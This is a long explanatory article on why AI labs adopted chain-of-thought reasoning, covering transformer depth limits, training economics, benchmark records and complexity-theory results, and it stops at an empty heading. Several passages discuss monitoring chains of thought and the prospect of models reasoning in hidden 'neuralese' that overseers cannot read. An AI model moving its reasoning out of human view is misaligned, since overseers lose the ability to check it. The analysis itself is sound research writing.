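# Why AI labs prioritised reasoning, and whether chain of thought is the best route to capability or mainly serves human readers

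## What step-by-step reasoning is, and two explanations of why labs pursued it

A language model is a computer program that answers a question by continuing the text, one small piece at a time. In step-by-step reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps, such as the lines of a calculation, before it gives its answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought (CoT). Since September 2024, when the American company OpenAI announced its o1 model, every leading AI company has trained models to write long chains of thought before answering.

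Some people think the labs turned to reasoning because it is the most valuable skill a model can have. Others suspect that the labs like steps in plain English largely because people can follow them, and that a model doesn't particularly need sentences to reason. The dispute is partly technical, so it helps to start with what happens inside a model when it writes a word.

### How a language model produces text

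Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the numbers, using the hidden states of earlier tokens as well. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for each entry in the vocabulary, and the software picks one token using those probabilities. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred forward passes.

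Nearly all leading systems use this design, the transformer, and two of its limits matter here. One is that each model has a fixed number of layers. The online essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* ("neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in hidden states instead of words) gives figures for Qwen3-235B, a large open model with 94 layers. Each layer involves five operations that must happen one after another, so a single forward pass allows 470 in a row, however hard the question is.

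The other limit is that information only travels up the stack. A result from layer 50 can reach layer 51, for the same token or a later one, but it cannot go directly back to layer 10. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that the only way back is through the written text. Each token produced at the top of the stack becomes input at the bottom, so it can carry an intermediate result back to the start. Any calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack can perform therefore has to pass through written tokens, which serve as the model's working memory.

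In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a different problem followed by only its answer, the model copied that format and wrongly replied 27. When the prompt also showed the working for the sample problem, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, that 3 + 6 = 9, and that the answer was 9.

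The network was the same both times. To answer immediately, it had to do both the subtraction and the addition in the computation before the first digit of the answer. When it wrote out the steps, it did the subtraction first and wrote "3" into the text. Every later forward pass had that 3 as an input, so only the addition remained. Current models can do a sum this small without writing out steps, but they reach the same limit on harder problems.

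### From scratchpads to reasoning models

The idea of letting a model write out its working is older than o1. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) observed that language models could write short computer programs but were poor at predicting those programs' output. They attributed this partly to the forward pass, which does not let the model use more computation on a harder problem before producing output. Without changing the model's architecture, they trained it to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the scratchpad records that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, and then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8.

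Nye and colleagues trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while larger models with one did better than smaller ones. In a polynomial evaluation task, a scratchpad raised the accuracy of a model trained on the task from 31.8% to 50.7%. When the team had only 374 human-written programming problems to train on, however, the scratchpad model did worse, predicting 5% of program outputs correctly compared with 10% for the model that answered directly.

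Wei and colleagues then showed that a large enough model needed no special training. Their method, chain-of-thought prompting, placed eight worked examples in the prompt. It raised the score of Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a standard collection of math word problems. Gains appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models tended to write fluent but illogical steps and to score worse than when they answered directly. Scores on single-step problems improved little or not at all.

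With o1, OpenAI turned step-by-step reasoning from a prompting technique into a trained skill. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how the model practised writing long, productive chains of thought through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The industry calls a language model trained this way a reasoning model. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult exam for American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). The company rewarded an experimental version, R1-Zero, for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but placed no constraint on the reasoning itself. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already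 Been Made* that the technique had taken OpenAI years to develop and reached Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within months.

Two years on, the strongest models reason by default, and in some of them reasoning cannot be turned off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that a request to disable thinking on Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error. OpenAI's developer documentation describes the same behaviour for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It also says that a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one request. The customer pays for these tokens but cannot see them. OpenAI still offers a setting with no reasoning for some older models, and suggests it for work such as voice and classification, where speed matters more than careful thought.

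### The rival explanations

Labs usually say they pursue reasoning for its practical value. In January 2024, months before o1, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told Bill Gates that "maybe the most important areas of progress will be around reasoning ability" (transcript in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'*). On this view, a model that can work through a long problem can write software, check a proof or carry out a research task, and most of what customers will pay for depends on that ability. McGrew expected every lab to focus on reasoning for a slightly different reason. He said a new technique comes with an "overhang" of easy improvements in computing power, data and algorithms. A lab might therefore pursue reasoning because it is the most valuable skill, or because for a year or two it is the easiest way to improve models. These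 two motives are hard to tell apart from outside.

The legibility explanation concerns the form that reasoning takes, and specifically how easily a person can read and follow it. People want to see how a model reached its answer before they rely on it, and steps in ordinary language let them. Developers read the steps to find out why a prompt went wrong, and labs use them to detect misuse. Signs of this motive appear in the labs' own accounts. OpenAI listed the ability to observe the model's thinking "in a legible way" among o1's safety advantages. DeepSeek's R1-Zero produced chains of thought that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the target language, and kept it for readability even though its own tests found a slight loss in performance.

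DeepSeek's reward is good evidence that the company cared which words the model used, but it had already chosen to have the model reason in words, so the reward is weaker evidence of why it made that choice. The history also counts somewhat against the legibility explanation. Nye and colleagues mentioned that reading scratchpads helped them find errors, and Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window" into the model, while warning that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question. But both papers emphasised accuracy and treated readability as an added benefit.

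OpenAI showed o1's users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the raw text, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain. It also chose not to train the chain to comply with its policies or to please users, arguing that reasoning trained to look acceptable would reveal little to a monitor. If legibility helps explain OpenAI's approach to o1, the intended readers are mainly its own staff and the automated systems that check the model. A customer who wants a clear explanation doesn't need the raw chain, because the final answer can provide one.

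A third possibility is that text is the easiest medium to train. Before any reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict an enormous quantity of human writing, which is full of arguments, proofs and worked solutions. No comparable archive of reasoning in hidden states exists. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adds that a transformer can process all the tokens in a training text at the same time, because the text is complete before training begins. A network that needs its own previous hidden state before each step has to process the text in order, which is much slower.

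On this account, nobody had to choose to make reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues use the term "natural language prior" to mean that models learn the ordinary meanings of words from human text and keep using words in much the same way when they reason. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, rely on a similar idea to decide which parts of a model's computation count as readable. They ask whether the tokens got their meanings from training on material that people can understand, and they accept that later training may still make a particular chain of thought unreadable. Reasoning steps would then be readable because of the training data, and that readability could fade. However, converting hidden states into words takes extra computation and can lose information, which is why some researchers are trying to let models reason directly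 in hidden states (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

### Three separate questions

These explanations compete less than they seem to. Practical value is a reason for wanting a model that reasons. Legibility and ease of training are reasons for having it reason in text. Someone can accept the practical-value explanation in full and still think that text is a poor medium, or a temporary one. Much of the public argument becomes clearer once it separates three questions:

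- Is reasoning ability worth pursuing, compared with other things a lab could improve?
- Is it worth buying that ability with test-time compute, meaning computation spent while the model answers a question, as opposed to computation spent on training it beforehand?
- Should that computation pass through text that people can read?

Exam scores are fairly weak evidence of whether the ability is worth pursuing, because few customers need exam problems solved. Better evidence is which real work tasks models with stronger reasoning complete, and what people will pay for the results. OpenAI reported some early, mixed evidence of this kind. Human raters who compared anonymous responses preferred o1-preview, the first public version of o1, to GPT-4o by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some language tasks.

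For test-time compute, the useful evidence compares accuracy with cost, both for one model at several levels of effort and for a larger model that answers immediately. Lengthening the chain of thought is only one way to use more compute. On the AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem. The score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when it ranked 1,000 attempts with a separately trained scoring function. These gains came from more attempts, without lengthening any single chain. A result like this supports using more compute but doesn't establish what form it should take.

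Whether the computation should pass through text is the hardest of the three to test, because an experiment has to change the text while keeping the amount of computation roughly constant. Wei and colleagues made an early attempt with LaMDA, another Google model, which solved 6.5% of the GSM8K problems directly and 14.3% with a chain of thought. It solved 6.4% when prompted to write a row of dots instead of the steps, so extra tokens alone did not help. It solved 6.1% when it wrote the steps after the answer. Steps in that position would be just as legible to a human reader, yet the gain disappeared, which suggests that the model was using the steps when they came first. However, the tests relied on prompts alone, and LaMDA had not been trained to make use of dots. The tests also don't compare text with a network built to reason in hidden states, which would require two models of similar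 size and training.

A lab's motives for keeping reasoning in text are easiest to infer when legibility and performance conflict and the lab has to give up some of one. DeepSeek's language reward was a small example of this conflict. A larger one may have arisen in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model to do more of its computation between written tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report. He replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring the chain of thought, and that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

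## The argument that reasoning brings the most practical value

OpenAI's o1 announcement opened with two graphs of the model's accuracy on the AIME exam, one plotted against the computation spent on reinforcement learning and the other against the computation spent on answering. Accuracy rose steadily in both, but the horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each further gain required multiplying the computation. OpenAI said that the limits on scaling this method "differ substantially" from those on pretraining, the initial training on human text. It expected o1 and its successors to open up new uses in science, coding and mathematics.

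### What the labs said they wanted

OpenAI believed in reasoning models more than a year before it had one to sell, so it was acting on the value it expected from them rather than on sales. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates this confidence to mid-2023, when an internal project called RLSlow produced the first results suggesting that the training of reasoning models would scale. He recalls spending that night at the office, thinking less about benchmark scores or products than about the prospect of machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". This is an executive's recollection three years later, so it is not neutral evidence.

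Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, gave a more economic account in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He had thought that a lab with a quadrillion dollars might reach superintelligence by training ever larger models, but that training would become unaffordable long before then. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, agreed that the field needed something else and persuaded him that reasoning might not be so hard. Brown also recalled that many colleagues cared about reasoning because they had plenty of computing power but worried about running out of text to train on, so they wanted methods that learned more from the same data.

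Sutskever made that worry public in December 2024, after leaving OpenAI. He warned at the NeurIPS research conference that computing power was still growing while the supply of training data was not, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*. CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training* quotes him: "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end." He called data "the fossil fuel of AI" because there is only one internet.

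Pretraining has not ended. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that improved pretraining was making models much smarter even when they wrote out no reasoning. Sutskever's point about the supply of human text may still be correct, since pretraining can improve without more of it if models learn more from the same text or write new training material. But the shortage was a stronger reason to pursue reasoning in 2023 than it is now.

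Other labs described similar hopes. Irpan (2024) drew on an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested thinking about the "marginal returns on intelligence", meaning how much more a task yields when the worker is smarter. Irpan inferred that AI labs have an incentive to look for fields where those returns are high, and named research as one. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, called extra computation at answer time a critical step towards agents that improve themselves. It also raised the possibility that a small model on a phone or laptop could do work that would otherwise need a data centre. DeepSeek's motives are easier to infer from what it built, since the company trained R1-Zero on problems whose answers a program could check.

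### Replacing training with thinking time

The hoped-for practical value of reasoning depends on whether a model can make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer. If it can, a lab can spend less on training and pay for the extra thinking as the model answers each question.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured such a trade in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks using AlphaZero, a method by which a program learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program uses its network to guide a search through possible continuations. Jones varied the size of that search from 1 position to 512. On a 9×9 board, ten times as much training let a program reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search. Jones had expected improving play to take much less computation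 at test time than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones suggested that this is because a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position the program might meet. Jones credited the idea for the measurement to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

Brown had learned a similar lesson from poker. In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture at Stanford, Brown (2026) described how a yearly contest between research groups' poker programs became a race to build larger models. In 2015 his group's program, Claudico, played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds (the game's standard forced bet) per hundred hands. The group then worked on making its programs plan during the hand, and its next program beat top professionals in 2017. Some years later, while at Meta's research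 laboratory, Brown told Imbue that language-model researchers were putting their effort into larger training runs but keeping the computation used for each answer fixed.

Estimates of the exchange rate vary widely. Jones found something close to parity in Hex. According to the notes accompanying the Latent Space interview, one unit of test-time compute can be worth a model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger, but the notes don't define the unit. Search is also much easier to run in board games and poker because they have exact rules and a clear winner, which most questions people ask a language model lack.

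Snell and colleagues tested the trade on PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, using problems from high-school mathematics competitions. They had the model use extra computation either to revise its own answer repeatedly or to generate many partial solutions while a second model scored each step. They compared the results with those of a model about 14 times larger that answered once.

To make the comparison fair, they gave both models the same total computation over their lifetimes. Training a model takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each training token, and writing takes roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token written. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can multiply its spending on answers by

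M + 3 × (training tokens ÷ answer tokens) × (M − 1).

Suppose the small model has 1 billion parameters, trains on 1 trillion tokens, and would normally write 160 billion tokens of answers over its lifetime. Training takes 6 units of computation, where a unit is 10²¹ operations, and answering takes 0.32. A model 14 times larger takes 84 units to train and 4.48 to run, or 88.48 in all. With the same total, the small model has 82.48 units left after training, 258 times what it would normally use for answers. It can therefore write about 129,000 tokens per question instead of 500.

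Suppose instead that the model becomes popular and writes 22 trillion tokens. The small model's normal answers take 44 units of compute. The larger model takes 84 units to train and 616 to run. With the same total, the small model has 694 units left for answers after its own training, which is only about 16 times the normal amount. Heavy use makes training a small part of the larger model's total compute, so avoiding that training saves little.

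Both ratios of answer tokens to training tokens come from the experiment. On easy and medium problems, or when there were few answers to write, a smaller model that thought longer usually beat the larger one. The larger model usually won on hard problems or when there were many answers to write, and on the hardest problems extra thinking helped very little. Brown made the same point to Latent Space, saying that a pigeon would not get better at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years. He doubted that reasoning training would have achieved much with a model as weak as GPT-2.

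The study predates large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, so its exact numbers don't carry over to current reasoning models. It also left out the compute needed to judge how hard each problem was, which took 2,048 sample answers per problem. Its reasoning about heavy use still applies, and is a problem for the simplest version of the labs' case, because a larger model is most worthwhile when a chatbot has a huge number of users. Longer thinking is easier to justify when a model gives fewer answers and each one is more valuable.

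Time is another limit. Brown said in his Stanford lecture that o1 worked over seconds, its successor o3 over minutes, and OpenAI's system for the International Mathematical Olympiad over hours, while current systems built around several model runs work for days or weeks. A model has to write its chain of thought in order, so a lab cannot shorten the wait just by adding chips. Brown also noted that evaluating a model that thinks for three weeks takes at least three weeks.

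### The economic argument

The labs also argue that hard tasks with many steps are worth more than easy ones. Small error rates compound over such tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, will finish a 20-step task about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time. OpenAI reported that o1 had learned to notice and correct its own mistakes, an ability that is far more useful on long tasks than on short ones. Many everyday requests gain little from it. Irpan admitted to often asking questions that a weaker, faster model could have answered.

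A lab must also be able to train the skill. In a February 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett explained that reinforcement learning suits some tasks better than others because it needs a great many scored attempts. A proof-checking program can automatically score large numbers of mathematical proofs, while a robot arm learning to load a dishwasher may need several minutes for a single attempt. Training can cost little when attempts are cheap to check. Barnett cited a colleague's estimate that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the reinforcement learning for R1, when leading labs often spent tens of millions on pretraining one model.

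Coding appears to meet both conditions, because companies pay programmers well and a program can test the code. Agent work, in which a model operates software through many steps without supervision, partly meets them. It is easier to test whether an agent booked the right flight than whether it wrote a useful report. Coding also appeals to labs because AI research consists largely of code. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by focusing on it, but that automating AI research, including alignment research, was more urgent.

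The argument is plausible, but its weak point is the assumption that tasks that are easy to check are close enough to the tasks customers want done.

### Barnett's objection

Barnett accepted that reasoning training works, but argued that the skills it improves most would not be the most economically valuable ones. In an article for Epoch AI, he defined "pure reasoning tasks" by two criteria. Pretraining data must contain a lot of relevant information, and a program, or another model that is reliable at judging them, must be able to check solutions easily. Standard programming puzzles meet both criteria. Some work without a formally correct answer might also meet them, as long as good work is easy to recognise. Barnett thought that models could improve a great deal at legal writing, theoretical science and financial modelling.

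He gave about a 3 in 5 chance that, by the end of 2027, an AI would be better than any individual mathematician at proving or disproving arbitrary mathematical statements, given 30 days for each. He compared the situation to the years before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, when a rapid increase in computing power surprised most forecasters.

He argued that most jobs fail one or both criteria. A model can read the manual for video editing software, but nobody has written down everything a good editor knows about whether a cut looks right, and feedback on individual cuts is slow and expensive. He therefore expected AI systems that could reliably operate a computer to arrive significantly later than strong mathematical reasoners. For a time, AI might surpass the best humans at logic and programming and still struggle with ordinary office software. He also doubted that reasoning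 models would automate AI research from end to end within a few years, because so much of that research depends on the results of experiments.

Barnett also doubted that reasoning would overturn the labs' business. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that if computation moved from training to answering, the labs would lose some of the advantage of paying a large sum once for training and then serving each extra customer cheaply. Ord had also considered the opposite possibility, that labs would keep most of their computation in-house and use models' reasoning to train the next models. Barnett guessed that the two effects would roughly cancel out, as they had for earlier techniques that traded computation in training for computation in answering, though he acknowledged having little data.

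In the Latent Space interview, Brown answered this kind of scepticism by pointing to Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. No simple program can check such a report, yet many people used the product and Brown thought it did very well. This is reasonable evidence that reasoning skill extends beyond tasks that a program can check, but weaker evidence that the reports are good enough to replace paid work, since popularity doesn't measure accuracy.

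### The record to late 2026

On mathematics, Barnett's forecast has held up well. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems. Astra also contributed to new results about prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced that figure to 240, and a proof that Astra helped produce reduced it to 186.

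Computer use has lagged, though it is improving quickly. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests work on a computer's screen and gives credit for partly finished tasks. It took around 40 minutes per task. On AutomationBench, a test of professional work, it scored 41.4%, up from 18.1% for OpenAI's previous leading model. Percentages from different tests have no common scale, so they don't show how large the lag is. Barnett predicted that computer use would lag, and Pachocki gave a similar reason for it, writing that current methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than ones that are hard to quantify.

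Programming fits the forecast less neatly. Barnett had grouped it with logic, among the skills in which AI would surpass people. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch's capabilities index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The unevenness is greater in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Such code has to be fast and fit into a large existing system, and a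 short set of tests probably captures only part of that. Barnett's criteria can explain this result better than his example of programming did.

Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Researchers also still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks they do regularly in their own jobs at Epoch, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In an earlier, smaller attempt by their colleague Anson Ho, AI had failed every task. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real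 work?*, and none met the standard for an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's combined benchmark index.

One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and Epoch's work involves more writing and judgement than many jobs. Even so, a 17-point difference between models with similar benchmark scores is a reason for caution in using those scores to estimate economic value. Hong and colleagues gave some reasons for the mismatch: benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, they often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do rather than what people can do, and labs sometimes train models for the tests.

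Barnett was therefore largely right about the order in which abilities would arrive. His argument is weaker against the broader claim that reasoning is valuable, because a tool that finishes nearly half of a research lab's two-to-four-hour tasks is very useful to the lab even if it cannot replace a researcher.

### How much of the value comes from reasoning

AI companies' sales don't show how much of their models' improvement comes from reasoning training, because the models that brought in the money differ from their predecessors in many ways. OpenAI attributed Astra to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and described targeted training for professional work and a new way for the model to keep notes during long coding sessions. Sales are particularly hard to interpret now that the strongest models reason by default and few customers are choosing between a reasoning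 model and an equally good one without reasoning.

In mid-2025 customers could still choose between models with and without reasoning, and the evidence that reasoning was more useful to them was mixed. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reported that AI use at the automation company Zapier was growing exponentially, and that the growth came from models without reasoning. Users did not always prefer o3, a reasoning model, to the older GPT-4o. Reasoning could also be extremely expensive. A preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC Prize's first puzzle test at about $200 per task, while the version OpenAI released scored 60.8% at its high setting for about 50 cents per task.

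Low use in 2025 may partly reflect ignorance rather than weak demand, since Brown complained at around that time that many people did not know o3 existed. High use in 2026 is also an imperfect sign of demand, because it partly reflects the default setting.

Figures from inside the labs are more direct but just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, as they used coding agents more. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that the available computing power had also grown substantially, which makes it difficult to isolate the agents' contribution. More hours of agent work need not produce proportionally more science. According to Udinmwen, the heaviest users among the researchers also ran up computing costs of as much as $23,000 a day.

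The adoption of reasoning by every leading lab is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Brown told Latent Space about a researcher who left OpenAI for a competitor before the o1 announcement and thought that colleagues were exaggerating the importance of the work. After the announcement, the competitor redirected its whole research agenda towards reasoning. By mid-2025, ARC Prize counted even Anthropic, which it called a staunch proponent of scaling up pretraining, among the labs using chains of thought. If several labs changed course because they saw one lab's results, their decisions were not independent judgements. The labs that followed may have recognised a valuable method or feared falling behind on the benchmarks that customers and investors follow, and either motive would have led to the same decision.

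A more direct test would be what customers pay for extra thinking when the same model offers a cheaper setting for the same task. The answer probably differs widely between fields. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* around the areas where they think frontier models are worth most. Its 206 tasks cover fields including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance and software engineering, and deliberately leave out government and real estate. They think many tasks in the economy are already not valuable enough to justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, and they expect the value of the best models to become more concentrated.

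## Why written steps let a model solve harder problems

Extra thinking helps more on some problems than on others, partly for mathematical reasons. Since 2023, researchers have proved theorems about which problems a transformer can solve in one forward pass and which it can solve only by writing out steps. These theorems concern what a network could compute with ideal parameters, and most of them describe what happens as a problem grows without limit.

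Five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row. The model reads a list of instructions, each swapping the cups in two positions, and has to give the final order. The order of the instructions matters, so the model can't find the answer by counting how often each swap appears. Starting from ABCDE, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 gives BCADE, while the same swaps the other way round give CABDE. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) points out that a chess move or a new value for a variable in a program, like a swap, updates a state that the model has to track.

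### Tracking the cups in one pass

A person would follow the cups one swap at a time. A model using that method in a single forward pass would need at least one layer per swap, so Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers, could follow at most 94 swaps.

A transformer can do better because it processes all the tokens in its input at once. Given eight swaps, it can simultaneously combine the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, which leaves four rearrangements. It can then combine those in pairs to leave two, and combine those two to get the answer. Eight swaps therefore take three rounds, and each doubling of the number of swaps adds one more.

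*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows how to build a transformer that works this way. To answer a yes-or-no question about n swaps, such as whether the cups finish in their starting order, it needs 4 × log₂ n + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up. A thousand swaps would need 45 layers, and 94 layers would be enough for about 4 million. One pass therefore has a limit, but for this puzzle the limit is, in theory, far beyond anything a user is likely to ask.

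Trained networks do much worse. Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five items, and found that doubling the length a network could track took about 4.8 more layers. On their fitted line, a 6-layer network tracks about 23 rearrangements and a 24-layer network about 310. Doubling the network's width, the number of values in each hidden state, added only about seven rearrangements. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Ceiling of a Task* and found that networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers could track about 8, 30 and 110 rearrangements, respectively.

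### What a fixed number of layers can compute

In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, TC0 is a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. These circuits are built from four kinds of simple gates. One checks whether all its inputs are on, another whether any of them is, and another whether more than half are, while the fourth reverses a signal. The circuits can get wider as the input gets longer, but the number of layers must stay the same, and the number of gates must grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

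In a forward pass, a longer prompt gives the network more tokens to process in parallel but no more layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, concludes that essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0.

TC0 circuits can count because they have gates that check for a majority. They can therefore decide whether a light is on after a long series of flicks of its switch, since only the number of flicks matters. They can also multiply long numbers. They can even solve the puzzle with four cups, because mathematicians can break down the rearrangements of four items into a few stages in which order doesn't matter, though they cannot do this for five items.

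There is good reason to believe that the five-cup puzzle lies outside TC0, though nobody has proved it. NC1, a class that contains TC0, allows the depth of the circuit to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. In 1986 David Barrington proved that a very shallow circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into one of tracking rearrangements of five items. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) adds that every rearrangement is a series of two-item swaps, so restricting the puzzle to swaps doesn't make it easier. If circuits of fixed depth could solve the five-cup puzzle at every length, they could therefore solve everything in NC1, including working out whether an arbitrarily complicated logical formula is true. Most complexity theorists think this very unlikely, but as of August 2026 nobody had proved that TC0 and NC1 differ.

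The conjecture is not needed if the arithmetic is modelled more strictly. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed that real models round the result of every addition to a fixed number of digits. They proved that, with this rounding, one forward pass falls within a smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates. Mathematicians have proved that AC0 circuits cannot tell whether a long list contains an odd or an even number of ones, and that they cannot solve the five-cup puzzle either.

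### Writing the arrangement after each swap

Suppose the model now writes down the order of the cups after every swap. To write the 500th arrangement, it needs only the 499th, which is already in the text, and the 500th swap, which is in the prompt. Each arrangement takes the same few layers to compute, whether the list has ten swaps or ten million. Li and colleagues describe writing an intermediate result into the text as resetting its depth to zero.

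In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer's abilities grow with the number of steps it may write. The table combines their results with a tighter limit on what short chains can do, from Li and colleagues and from Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper.

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
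|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | The five-cup puzzle, and every other problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, meaning those an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n |

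A logarithmic number of steps means about 10 for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. Li and colleagues explain why so few steps don't let a model solve harder problems. If a model writes 10 tokens and each is one of two symbols, it could write only 1,024 different chains. A wide, shallow circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written after the tokens before it. With 1,000 tokens, the number of possible chains has more than 300 digits, which is far too many to check this way.

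When the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, the proof follows the cups method. Each written token encodes the current state, and the network computes the next state from that token and the next instruction. Finding the right instruction is the difficult part, because the network has to match a count of the steps written so far to a position in the prompt. Merrill and Sabharwal do this with the network's normalisation operation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, so that equal counts produce identical lists.

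The proofs assume an idealised form of attention (the operation that lets one token use information from others), in which the best-matching tokens share all the weight equally and the rest get none. They also assume a slightly more general normalisation than real models use, and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps, as in the last row of the table, is probably too expensive to be useful.

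Li and colleagues reached a similar result by having the transformer simulate a circuit. Each written token records the output of one gate, so T steps are enough for any circuit with T gates. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that transformers of constant size can solve basic mathematical tasks by writing derivations in a common mathematical format, which is closer to what a person would write. Ordinary written working is therefore enough for some of these problems, though the result doesn't show that it is the best format.

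Small experiments are consistent with the theory. When Li and colleagues trained transformers to combine rearrangements of five items, those without a chain of thought mostly scored around 20%, the same as guessing one number out of five. Only models with a chain solved the task well. To test whether the chain helped simply by giving the models more information during training, the team trained other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements without being able to read them back as input. These models still failed on the longer problems.

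He and colleagues trained models that tracked up to 128 rearrangements perfectly when they used a chain of thought. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the same as choosing at random from the 60 possible answers. They also proved more generally that if the replacement doesn't depend on the chain's content, no transformer can do better than the best shallow circuit.

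### How many steps a problem needs

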